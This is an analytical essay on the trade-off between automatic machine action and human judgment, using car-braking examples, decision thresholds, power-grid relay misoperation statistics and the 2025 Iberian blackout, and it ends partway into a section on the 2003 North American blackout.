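*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) makes a more general case for letting machines take over. In its first example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does not react. A computer judges whether the situation is unsafe and, if so, whether the driver is already braking. It can be wrong about either, and Inagaki and Sheridan assume the two kinds of error are independent. If the computer concludes the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking, it either sounds a warning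 or brakes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of cases in which the driver is not braking. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of the accidents. A warning works only if the driver also responds properly, so if 70% of drivers do, warnings prevent about 66%. Automatic braking always does at least as well as a warning in this calculation, because the warning's success rate is also multiplied by the probability that the driver responds properly, which cannot exceed 1.

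A system that warns the driver and one that brakes automatically are equally likely to respond to a danger that doesn't exist, since both rely on the same computer. But a false warning annoys the driver and may make the driver trust the system less, while false braking could get the car hit from behind.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting a machine take over may be indispensable when safety is a major factor. Their equations support only the narrower claim that automatic braking prevents more of the accidents it is meant to prevent. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss the harm from false braking but do not quantify it, and they do not include how often the road is actually dangerous. In the decision rule's terms, they compare 1 with rh and leave out C, L and p. Automatic braking could cause more accidents than it prevented if false braking were common enough.

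The second example is a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder, or block the manoeuvre. Blocking prevents the most accidents, but it also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because the driver cannot override it. The computer is more likely to be wrong here than with braking, because it has to infer what the driver intends from clues such as glances at the side mirror.

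Inagaki and two other colleagues tested automatic braking and automatic blocking of lane changes in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no errors. Drivers readily accepted the braking but did not fully accept the blocking, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing something they have failed to do, but are more reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. Operators of industrial systems might show similar resistance.

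A computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, as an earthquake system can by waiting for a second station. But a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond, so waiting hurts deferral to the driver much more than it hurts automatic action.

If 10 of 100 early alerts are real, acting on all of them immediately costs 90C in needless actions. Passing them to the operator from the earlier example, who is always in time, costs 14C. But if the equipment is fast enough to wait a few more seconds, and new data rules out 80 of the 90 false alerts by then, acting automatically on the remaining 20 costs only 10C. Comparing a person and a machine at the moment the alert first sounds can therefore be misleading, because the person needs the alert early, when it is least reliable, but the machine may be able to wait.

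### Wrong probabilities and disputed costs

The decision rule needs an accurate estimate of p. Suppose a model puts p at 20%, but only 5% of such alerts are real. If the operator responds in time half the time, the threshold for automatic action is 15%, so the overestimate causes the equipment to act. Acting has the highest expected loss of the three options, at 0.95C, compared with 0.5C for ignoring the alert and 0.31C for deferring to the operator.

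This kind of error is easy to make when threats are rare. Developers often train a model on a much higher share of failures than occurs in real life, because a realistic sample would contain hardly any. Horvitz's LookOut was first trained on 500 messages that were relevant to a calendar and 500 that were not, an even split that is unlikely to match a real inbox.

If half of a model's training examples were failures, an output of 0.8 means the evidence is four times as likely with a failure as without one. Where only 1 case in 10,000 is a real failure, the odds of failure given that output are 4 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.04%. The output must be corrected for the true base rate before it is compared with any threshold.

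Losses are often harder to estimate than probabilities. Wu and colleagues tested their method on an evacuation alarm for a hypothetical four-storey building in Los Angeles. They took estimates of 20 deaths in a full collapse and 2 in a partial one, assumed that the alarm would save 40% and 80% of those lives respectively, and counted the interruption to business as equivalent to 0.2 lives. Using a simpler rule matched to these losses, they found that the alarm should sound if the probability of collapse exceeded 0.6%. That threshold depends on a guess about how much lost business is equivalent to a life. They describe the 0.2 as reasonably low, and a higher figure would have raised the threshold.

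The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin wrote that the false ShakeAlert warning of December 2025 confused emergency managers as well as the public. That confusion is harmful, especially if people respond more slowly to the next warning, but it is hard to put a dollar value on the harm.

If L is infinite, the threshold falls to zero and the equipment should act on every alert, however unlikely the threat. But a needless action can also be catastrophic, for example if it cuts off power to a city in winter, and someone could argue that C is infinite too. The rule then gives no answer, so the people using it must use finite values for both.

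One way to approach the decision is to find the ratio of costs at which it would change. For the detector that checks once a minute, the ratio needed to justify automatic action is 101 if nobody could respond in time and about 1,800 if an operator always could. People who would never agree on exact values for L and C might still agree on whether their ratio is above or below 1,800.

Expected loss also counts one disaster costing 1,000C as no worse than 1,000 needless actions. Many people would disagree, particularly if the company or community could not recover from the disaster. Wu and colleagues' framework allows for this by replacing the cost with a utility function, which can give extra weight to large losses.

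### Actions that do harm when the threat is real

Most automatic actions have a cost or fail to stop some real threats, though the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. Minson and colleagues describe a printing company whose presses would jam in an earthquake, causing $1,000 of damage. Shutting them down first costs $200 in lost work whether or not the shaking turns out to be strong, so even a perfect warning system could save the company only 80% of the loss.

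To allow for this, let s be the chance that the action works and K the harm it does even when the threat is real. The benefit of acting on a real threat is then sL − K, which replaces L in the decision rule. For the printer, K is $200, so the benefit is $800, and the threshold when there is no time for human judgment rises from 17% to 20%.

The difference can be much larger. If L is 10C and the action works 70% of the time but does 3C of harm, the benefit is only 4C. The thresholds then rise from 9%, 15% and 64% to 20%, 31% and 82%.

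If K is greater than sL, acting makes things worse even when the alert is right, so no level of confidence can justify it. Rejecting a take-off well above V1 is one example. The evacuation alarm might be another. Wu and colleagues note that people in a real earthquake should drop, cover and hold on rather than try to leave the building, and they chose evacuation only to test their method.

Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake alerts are much use for shutting down nuclear reactors. They estimate that an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million, not including the effect on the reactor's lifespan. A shutdown would be worth that cost only if the equipment were very likely to suffer serious damage and the shutdown were very likely to prevent it.

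The adjusted rule still assumes that the person and the machine take the same action. An operator might have a gentler option, such as reducing the load on a line instead of disconnecting it. That would lower both C and K for deferral, making deferral more attractive than the thresholds suggest.

### Many devices acting on one error

The calculation also treats each alert as a separate decision, but a single error can reach many devices at once. ShakeAlert's false warning was for an earthquake that never happened, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The warning went out through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phones' operating systems. Using three channels gave no protection because they all relied on the same source.

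On a power grid, the harm from simultaneous errors can grow faster than the number of errors. Grid operators keep enough spare capacity to cover the loss of a large generator, but not a hundred generators at once. If each owner sets a threshold for automatic action based only on the harm from losing their own generator, every threshold can look reasonable even though together they endanger the grid.

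Suppose 100 devices use the same warning software. A real threat affects one device at a time, and L is 10C as before. Most false alarms also affect only one device and do harm C, but 1 in 50 comes from a shared fault that trips all 100 devices at once and does harm 2,000C. Counting each incident once, the average false alarm now does about 41C of harm. When nobody could respond in time, the threshold for automatic action rises from 9% to about 80%, even though 98% of false alarms do no more harm than before.

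Leaving the decision to human operators might limit the damage from a false alert. If 100 operators received the same false alert and each independently had a 10% chance of acting on it, about 10 devices would trip, compared with 100 under automatic action. But operators who see the same wrong data on the same kind of screen may well make the same mistake.

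## How often automatic grid protection acts wrongly

Comparing automatic action with human judgment requires knowing how often the automatic system is wrong. Good figures on that are rare, but they exist for power grids. In North America, owners of high-voltage equipment must report misoperations, which are failures of a protection system to work as intended. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the grid, collects the reports. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%.

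It is easy to misread that 5.6% without knowing what a relay does.

### From a fault to an open breaker

A relay depends on other equipment. *Misoperation Review 2024 Q2* (2024), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists five parts of a protection system: relays, devices that measure voltage and current, communication links, the substation's battery-backed power supply and control circuitry. A defect in any of these can cause a misoperation.

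Suppose lightning causes a short circuit halfway along a 345-kilovolt line that is 100 kilometres long and has a relay at each end. (The numbers here are illustrative.) Instruments in the substation scale the line's voltage and current down to levels the relay can handle, and the relay samples them many times every sixtieth of a second.

The relay then compares the measurements with its settings. A distance relay, a common type on transmission lines, divides voltage by current to get the impedance in ohms, which indicates the distance to a fault. In normal service, the line might have 200,000 volts and 500 amps, which gives 400 ohms. The short circuit lowers the voltage to 100,000 volts and raises the current to 5,000 amps, which gives 20 ohms. This line has 0.4 ohms per kilometre, so the fault is 50 kilometres away.

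An engineer has set the relay to trip immediately when it measures less than 32 ohms, which covers the first 80 kilometres. The setting doesn't cover the line's full 100 kilometres because a small measurement error could make a fault just beyond the line look like one just inside it. A second setting extends to 48 ohms, or 120 kilometres, but the relay waits about 0.35 seconds before tripping for faults in that added range.

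That delay is a problem for a fault 90 kilometres away. The relay at the far end is only 10 kilometres from the fault and trips at once, but the near relay would wait, and current would keep flowing into the fault from the near end. So the two relays exchange signals. In a permissive scheme, a relay that detects a fault in the direction of the line sends a signal, and the other relay skips its delay if it has detected the fault too. In a blocking scheme, a relay that detects a fault behind it, outside the line, sends a signal that stops the other relay from tripping early. If no such signal arrives, the other relay trips quickly.

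If the communication link breaks, a permissive scheme may trip too slowly, while a blocking scheme may disconnect a healthy line because of a fault on a neighbouring line. The choice between them is a trade-off between relay security (not tripping unnecessarily) and dependability (tripping when needed).

Finally, the relay connects the substation's battery to a coil that trips the circuit breaker. For the fault halfway along the line, the relay might take 20 milliseconds and the breaker another 50. Many breakers reclose automatically after a pause, because an arc started by lightning usually goes out once the current stops.

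### Backup relays and remedial action schemes

The 0.35-second delay gives the next line's own protection time to work. If that line has a fault, its relay and breaker should clear it in about 70 milliseconds. If the breaker sticks, a breaker-failure relay trips the breakers around it, perhaps 250 milliseconds after the fault began. A margin of 100 milliseconds brings the total to 0.35 seconds. Without this delay, a backup relay would disconnect a healthy line every time the neighbouring line had a fault within the relay's reach.

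Delays that were right when an engineer chose them can become wrong when new power plants change how much current flows into a fault. *RF Protection System Workshop Presentations August 2024* (2024), from ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that work with NERC, describes NERC's requirement for keeping relays operating in the intended order. Owners must either restudy their relay coordination at least every six years, or compare fault currents with a baseline in that time and restudy wherever the currents have changed by 15% or more.

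A line relay protects a single line using measurements from its ends, while a remedial action scheme protects a wider part of the grid, often by disconnecting working equipment. Suppose two lines carry a total of 2,000 megawatts from a group of power plants to a city, and each can carry at most 1,500. If one line trips, all 2,000 megawatts shift to the other. A remedial action scheme can detect the open line and immediately disconnect 500 megawatts of generation to keep the second line within its limit.

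A correct relay trip removes a faulted line that nobody could have used anyway, but a remedial action scheme disconnects working generators or customers, so it does harm even when it operates correctly and the threat is real. The scheme also depends on engineers having worked out in advance which combinations of outages call for which action.

NERC's misoperation standard excludes remedial action schemes, so the 5.6% misoperation rate does not cover them. That rate describes simple relays and is not evidence about more elaborate automatic control.

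### The North American record

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Sticht (2021) analysed NERC's data for 2016 to 2020 in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*. A protection system misoperates if it trips when it should not, fails to trip when it should, or trips too slowly. The overwhelming majority of misoperations were unnecessary trips.

| Misoperation | What happens | Share, 2016–2020 |
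|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary trip during a fault | The system trips for a fault on other equipment | 52.4% |
| Unnecessary trip without a fault | The system trips although there is no fault | 43.2% |
| Failure to trip | The system does not respond to a condition it should respond to | 3.1% |
| Slow trip | The system responds so late that other equipment's protection also operates | 1.4% |

NERC's counts have improved since then, though not dramatically. The rates below are calculations from those counts.

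| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The misoperation rate fell partly because the number of operations increased. Misoperations dropped by 7% between 2020 and 2024, while operations rose by 6%. If operations had stayed at their 2020 level, the rate would have fallen only to 5.9%.

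Regions differ more than years do. In 2024 the rate was a little over 4% in Texas and the Southeast and about 12% in the Northeast. The figures for 2025 are mixed. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports an increase from 4.6% to 6.0%. In the Midwest, Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, gives a rate of nearly 6% for 2024 and projects a similar one for 2025. The western grid had a rate of 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). (WECC is the Western Electricity Coordinating Council.)

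Misoperations look more alarming when measured by how many grid disturbances involve them. Of the 60 transmission-related events in 2024 that were serious enough to meet NERC's reporting criteria, 34 (57%) involved a misoperation. In 2023, 46 of 70 did (66%).

But those criteria almost guarantee a high share. NERC's *2024 BES Misops Workshop Presentations* (2024) defines one category of event as an unexpected outage of three or more facilities that is "contrary to design" and has a common cause. A relay that trips wrongly is one of the most obvious causes of an outage contrary to design. Of the 672 events of all kinds since 2019, including those in which a control room lost its monitoring systems, 198 (29%) involved misoperations.

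Few misoperations lead to a reportable event. There were 1,085 misoperations in 2024, and only 34 reportable events involved any. Even if each of those events involved several, that would be a small share of all misoperations. In Texas, misoperations contributed to only one categorised event in 2025.

### What the 5.6% measures

The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of operations, or times that protection systems acted. A classifier's false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless cases. In the previous section's example, 99% of the detector's alerts were false even though its false-positive rate was only 1%. So although 5.6% is higher than 1%, a relay with a 5.6% misoperation rate is far more reliable than that detector.

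For a relay, the harmless cases include every moment of normal service and every fault on neighbouring equipment. Nobody counts them, so the false-positive rate has to be estimated roughly. Suppose each of the 19,370 operations in 2024 cleared a fault that ten other protection systems also detected and should have left alone. Those systems would have had 193,700 chances to trip wrongly. If 52% of the 1,085 misoperations were unnecessary trips during faults, as in Sticht's data, about 570 of those chances led to a wrong trip, a rate of 0.3%. The figure of ten is a guess, and counting moments without a fault would make the rate much smaller.

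The misoperation rate can also be calculated per piece of equipment. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) counts 104 misoperations on 3,711 lines and transformers between 100 and 199 kilovolts, or one a year for every 36 of them.

The published rate is more closely related to the posterior probability, p. If we again apply Sticht's shares, about 1,036 of the 2024 misoperations would have been unnecessary trips. That is roughly 1 in 19 operations, so p is about 95%.

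Under the decision rule, that is a very strong case for automatic action. No operator can respond to a short circuit within 70 milliseconds, so the threshold is C/(C + L). A p of 95% exceeds it unless a needless trip does at least 19 times as much harm as a fault that nothing disconnects. For a single line, the needless trip normally does much less harm than the fault.

However, p depends on how often real faults happen, so the misoperation rate can rise even as the equipment improves. Suppose a region has 1,600 operations and 80 misoperations in a year, a rate of 5%, and half of the misoperations happen during faults. The utilities then trim the trees near their lines, which reduces operations and fault-related misoperations by a quarter. The region now has 1,200 operations and 70 misoperations, so its rate has risen to 5.8% even though it had ten fewer misoperations.

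ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) finds that misoperation rates in its region, which covers parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, are higher in the first and last quarters of every year. The rates rise because there is less lightning and vegetation to cause faults, so relays have fewer real faults to clear.

The Northeast's misoperation rate rose in 2024, as operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559 and misoperations rose from 145 to 191. NERC thinks the drop in operations is probably due to milder conditions, better vegetation control or investment in equipment. That drop explains about a third of the increase in the rate, and the rest comes from the increase in reported misoperations. NERC's partial explanations for the additional misoperations include flooding, repeated misoperations on equipment awaiting repair and one company's new reporting criteria.

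Comparisons between voltages have the same weakness. In ReliabilityFirst's region, the yearly misoperation rate from 2020 to 2024 ranged from 4.4% to 9.7% for 138-kilovolt equipment and from about 12 to 30% at 500 and 765 kilovolts. ReliabilityFirst isn't very worried about the higher rates, because they come from a small number of misoperations. That seems right as a judgment about the relays, but a wrong trip on a 765-kilovolt line can matter much more than one on a 138-kilovolt line.

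The counting rules also leave out some wrong trips. If the same protection system misoperates several times within 24 hours, the owner reports it once. If workers cause a trip while testing or maintaining equipment on site, it doesn't count as a misoperation. Both rules make sense for tracking defects in protection systems, but they make unnecessary power outages look rarer than they are.

### Where the errors come from

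People still cause many misoperations, even though automatic protection acts without waiting for an operator's decision. NERC attributes 43% of the 2024 misoperations to human performance, and WECC's figure for the western grid is 57%.

| Human cause | North America, 2024 | Western grid, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | 26% | 41% |
| Errors left behind by staff | 9% | 8% |
| Design errors | 4% | 5% |
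| Logic errors | 4% | 3% |
| Total | 43% | 57% |

In ReliabilityFirst's region, human error caused 39% of protection misoperations over five years. Failures of relays, communication links, power supplies and measuring circuits caused another 44%, and the remaining 17% had other or unknown causes.

A simple setting error can make a relay act wrongly even when it works as configured. ERCOT describes a wind plant that tripped during a fault elsewhere because one element of its protection had the wrong setting. A battery facility lost its main transformer because a backup relay had the wrong time delay.

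Most staff errors happen during installation or maintenance. ReliabilityFirst's examples include test switches left open, wiring mistakes and settings loaded into the wrong relay. Such a mistake may have no effect until a fault occurs nearby, possibly years later.

Sticht's data cover both older electromechanical relays, which work with coils and moving parts, and newer microprocessor relays, which are small computers. For electromechanical relays, device failures caused more than five times as many misoperations as incorrect settings. For microprocessor relays, incorrect settings, a human error, caused more than twice as many misoperations as device failures.

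Microprocessor relays accounted for at least 58% of misoperations, but they are now the standard choice and Sticht had no count of how many were in service, so the comparison doesn't show that they are worse. It does suggest that a relay with more settings gives engineers more chances to get one wrong. In the western grid, every 2024 misoperation from incorrect settings, logic errors or design errors involved a microprocessor relay. Misoperations from incorrect settings alone rose there from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, which WECC tentatively links to unfamiliar new relays and the loss of experienced staff.

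So automation shifts much of the human error from control-room operators to the engineers who choose the settings and the crews who maintain the equipment. This is mostly an improvement. An engineer choosing a setting, unlike an operator facing an alarm, has time to calculate it, test it and ask a colleague to check it. Correcting a setting also fixes the problem for every later fault, whereas an operator who handles one alarm correctly may still mishandle the next.

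People may not check a setting properly even when they have time. In its analyses of human error, Texas RE repeatedly finds inadequate procedures for catching mistakes. An engineer's error can also do more damage than an operator's, because a company may copy the same wrong setting to many relays.

Regular review seems to help. Misoperations in ReliabilityFirst's region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, and ReliabilityFirst believes its quarterly peer reviews contributed. The Southeast's regional body set up a task force on human error, and misoperations caused by human error fell by 34% in 2024, though NERC considers it too early to link the drop to the task force.

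Review is less useful when nobody can find the cause. In Texas, 17% of misoperations in 2025 had no known cause, and the same conditions could trigger them again. ReliabilityFirst adds that operators and utilities under pressure to restore power often re-energise equipment before anyone has diagnosed the trip, which can lead to a second misoperation. They could take longer to decide than the relay, which acts in milliseconds.

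### Rare failures to trip

If the 2016–2020 shares still held in 2024, there were about 34 failures to trip that year, compared with more than 1,000 unnecessary trips. One reason for the difference is that important lines often have two sets of relays. Either set can trip the line, so failures to trip are rarer and unnecessary trips are more common. NERC's definition also lowers the count of failures, because a broken relay does not count as a misoperation if the rest of the protection system still works correctly.

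Unnecessary trips also have more chances to occur because they can happen at any time, while a system can fail to trip only when a trip is needed.

Operations are a reasonable denominator for failures to trip, since most of them were responses to a real problem. Dividing 34 by 19,370 gives a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0018, or one in 570. Including slow trips raises it to about one in 400. Both rates are much worse than the one in 10,000 that the NRC once assumed for automatic controls, but far better than the one in ten that safety engineers usually allow for an operator's response to an alarm.

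When a protection system fails to trip, the fault stays on the grid until something else disconnects it. For this reason, WECC considers failures to trip and slow trips during a fault more severe than unnecessary trips. In the 345-kilovolt example, the normal protection clears the fault in 70 milliseconds. If that protection fails, a backup relay on the next line waits 350 milliseconds and its breaker takes another 50 to open, so the fault lasts nearly six times as long and, at the same current, releases proportionally more heat. Nearby generators cannot deliver their full power during that time, so they may speed up and fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

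The backup also disconnects more equipment. Suppose four lines meet at a substation, and the protection for one of them fails completely during a fault on that line. Relays at the far ends of the other three have to trip to stop current flowing into the fault, so the substation loses all four lines, whereas an unnecessary trip would have disconnected only one.

In the last quarter of 2025, six of the western grid's 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during faults. That is 11%, compared with 4.5% for all such misoperations in Sticht's national data, and WECC described it as higher than in a typical quarter. WECC rated the overall misoperation rate of 4.3% as favourable, but an overall rate can look good while the most dangerous errors are becoming more common.

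Unnecessary trips can also do harm, because more than half of them happen during a fault on other equipment, when the grid is already losing that equipment. Planners typically prepare for the loss of one or two elements at once, so a fault with one or two unnecessary trips can reach or exceed that limit. MRO, the Midwest's regional body, finds that misoperations of blocking schemes and overcurrent relays often accompany faults elsewhere, and that these are more likely to cause multiple outages than misoperations without a fault. It also singles out breaker-failure relays and the relays that protect a substation's central conductors, because a misoperation of either can make an event much more severe.

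NERC now gives each misoperation an impact score from about 0.3 to 1, based on the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of misoperation. One of the highest scores in ReliabilityFirst's region in 2024 was 0.94, for a protection system that failed to disconnect a generator during a fault. An earlier staff mistake caused the failure, which could have damaged the generator. The score combines weights for these factors. It does not measure actual harm or account for the state of the grid at the time, so an unnecessary trip gets the same score on a mild night, when other lines have plenty of spare capacity, as on a hot afternoon, when they are nearly full.

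## What blackouts show about automatic trips and slow human responses

A wrong trip usually disconnects one line or generator, but sometimes one trip leads to another until a whole region loses power. Investigators have reconstructed several of these collapses almost second by second, including what the automatic devices did and what people in the control rooms could see.

The most detailed recent case is from 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. Digital Substation (2026) reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and took 16 hours to restore it, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member investigation panel in March 2026. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) slides, which summarise those findings, describe the event as Europe's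 first blackout caused by excessively high voltage.

### Why losing a generator raised the voltage

*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the voltage rise through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Capacitors produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, while coils absorb it, which lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a nearly constant amount and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of its current.

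Suppose a line produces 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and, at 1,000 amps, absorbs the same amount. If the current falls to 800 amps, the line absorbs only 60 × 0.8², or about 38. The other 22 megavars go into the grid and raise the voltage. So anything that reduces the current on long lines, such as the loss of a distant power plant, tends to raise the voltage.

Spain's wind and solar plants made this worse. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so a plant that tripped stopped absorbing it. Portugal requires such plants to help control voltage automatically, and Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own that day.

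In the first large trip, the plants behind one transformer in Granada disconnected while supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars, according to *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025), the report by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica. The trip raised the voltage at the grid substation from just under 418 kilovolts to 424. Two more jumps of that size would have taken it past 435, the upper limit in Spain.

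### The half hour before the collapse

At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the Iberian grid, probably because of a faulty control at a solar plant in Badajoz. The swings lasted almost five minutes. A second oscillation, in which the Iberian grid swung against eastern Europe's, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22.

Human operators dealt with both oscillations by reconnecting ten high-voltage lines and cutting exports to France, following a protocol that the Spanish and French grid operators had agreed in advance. They also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. The oscillations stopped, but each of these steps raises voltage, and by 12:22 it was climbing.

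Control room operators noticed the problem and began switching reactors back on. They also asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia that could regulate voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to connect.

An earlier warning might not have given operators enough time to bring the gas plant online. Between 11:04 and 11:09 the voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts in some places, and transformers supplying the railway near Zaragoza tripped even though the grid voltage was within limits. Red Eléctrica now regards this as a prelude to what happened later. If its operators had called on the gas plant at 11:09, it would have connected at about 12:39, six minutes after the blackout. Hydroelectric plants generally start much faster. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that the public reports it reviewed do not discuss why operators did not use hydroelectric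 plants to damp the oscillations.

The grid operator had hours to decide whether to replace a generating unit in Andalusia. The unit was due to run all day on 28 April but became unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that another unit covered for it overnight, and that in the morning the operator concluded it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025.

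The utilities and the grid operator disagree about how visible the danger was. AELEC (2025), the Spanish utilities' association, reports that by noon its members' control centres had received 3.1 times as many high-voltage warnings as on a comparable day. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, maintains that nothing worth mentioning happened before noon. Both have a lot at stake, since Spain's regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026. Two of those companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, also paid for EPRI's review. The increase in warnings is hard to dismiss, but an operator could not have known from the number of warnings alone that the whole grid was about to collapse.

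### Ninety seconds

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) sets out the panel's timeline, in which the voltage began its final rise at 12:32:00. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller ones cut theirs by another 208. Demand on local networks rose by roughly 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar systems tripped on high voltage. Neither the grid operator nor the local network companies could see most of those rooftop systems.

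The Granada transformer tripped at 12:32:57. Plants in Badajoz tripped 19 seconds later, and plants in five provinces a second after that. Together these trips removed about 2,000 megawatts.

At 12:33:19, the grids of Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. The loss of generation was lowering the frequency, which triggered automatic load shedding, the disconnection of customers to match demand to supply. The load shedding worked as designed, but it also lightened the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. The lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, and by 12:33:24 the grid had collapsed, 27 seconds after the Granada trip.

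Nobody in a control room could have diagnosed this and responded in that time. An alarm set at the 435-kilovolt limit wouldn't have helped, because the grid voltage was still below it when the first two groups of plants tripped. Operators would have had to act before 12:32, when every reading was still within the permitted range.

### Trips that broke the rules and trips that obeyed them

Spanish rules require a plant to stay connected until the voltage at its connection to the 400-kilovolt grid reaches 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when the plant entered service. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements. The panel found that some protection thresholds were too low and that some relays tripped instantly, without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors'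 that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel also found relays measuring the voltage away from the plant's grid connection.

Red Eléctrica's own report goes through the trips one at a time:

| Time | Location | Generation lost | Red Eléctrica's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW | Improper |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz, first substation | 582 MW | Improper for solar-thermal plants; too little data on a photovoltaic plant |
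| 12:33:16 | Badajoz, second substation | 145 MW | Improper |
| 12:33:17–18 | Seville | 550 MW | Improper |
| 12:33:17–18 | Cáceres | 38 MW | Improper |
| 12:33:17–18 | Segovia, Huelva and another plant in Badajoz | 129 MW | Too little data |
| 12:33:17–18 | Badajoz, first substation again | 118 MW | None given |

By this count, improper trips removed at least 1,088 of about 1,917 megawatts, or 57%, not counting the mixed case at the first Badajoz substation. But Red Eléctrica benefits from blaming the plants, and the independent panel could not establish the cause of most of these trips because some plant owners and local network companies did not supply the data.

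The Badajoz trips also occurred close to the voltage at which the older limit let plants disconnect. Gouverneur gives the last readings there as between 429.9 and 434.0 kilovolts, at most about 5 kilovolts below that level.

Granada is the more interesting case, because the relay may have measured correctly and still broken the rule. The plants were on the 220-kilovolt side of a transformer whose ratio adjusts in steps, called taps, to keep the voltage on that side steady. Suppose the taps hold the plants' side at 230 kilovolts while the grid is at 390. If the grid then rises to 418 before the taps move, the plants' side rises in proportion, to about 246 kilovolts. That is above the 245-kilovolt limit for that part of the network, although 418 is well within the limit on the grid side. (The starting voltages are illustrative.)

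Red Eléctrica infers that something like this happened, and EPRI also describes fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side causing overvoltage on the other side. Bialek notes that tap changers have a deliberate delay to avoid needless operations. So the tap changer, which could have corrected the voltage, was slower than the relay that disconnected the plants. Raising the relay's threshold would have kept 355 megawatts online but might have exposed the plants' equipment to a voltage it could not withstand. Faster tap changers would have kept the plants online without that risk.

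Later trips could happen even with correct settings, because the rules allowed a plant to disconnect once the voltage at its connection passed 435 or 440 kilovolts. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid below 420 kilovolts, which would leave 15 to 20 kilovolts between the highest normal voltage and the first permitted trip. In Spain the gap was 5 kilovolts for some plants and zero for others. Load shedding also worked as the rules required, and it raised the voltage further.

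### The reactors that people switched by hand

At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. Minutes earlier, operators had switched off some of the rest when the oscillations were lowering the voltage. Switching each reactor back on required a decision and a manual command, and the operators did not have enough time.

EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. It also says that control-room software for checking the effects of such actions often runs only every 5 or 10 minutes, so an operator can switch faster than the software can check. That is an argument against manual switching even when there seems to be time for it.

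The panel recommends automatic control of reactors, and the decision rule for automatic action supports it. If a reactor connects needlessly, the voltage falls a little and someone can disconnect it, but if it connects too late, the country may lose power. The harm from connecting it needlessly is tiny by comparison, so even a weak warning would justify connecting it automatically.

The settings would still matter a lot. An automatic scheme set to act at 435 kilovolts would not have acted before the first large trip, which happened at 418. One that reacted instantly might have switched reactors in and out as the voltage swung during the oscillations. The slower of these took about 5 seconds per cycle, so a 10-second delay would have covered two full swings and still been much shorter than the 57-second climb before the Granada trip.

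Spain's large conventional generators already had automatic voltage control, but it underperformed. Several generators reached the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, and some seemed to be running on the manufacturer's default settings. In a statement on the panel's findings, Red Eléctrica (2026) stresses simulations, by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout does not happen if these generators absorb more reactive power.

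That is fairly strong evidence that better voltage control would have prevented the collapse. It is less clear that correct trip settings alone would have been enough, because the voltage was rising before any large plant tripped and the upper voltage margin was so small. Spain needed more automatic control of its reactors and better settings on the automatic systems it already had.

### August 2003: an hour without alarms

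The blackout of 14 August 2003, which left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, developed far more slowly than the Iberian one. At about 14:14, the control room alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The first of the utility's 345-kilovolt lines to touch a tree tripped at 15:05:41, and the uncontrollable phase began about an hour later, according to BTW Media.

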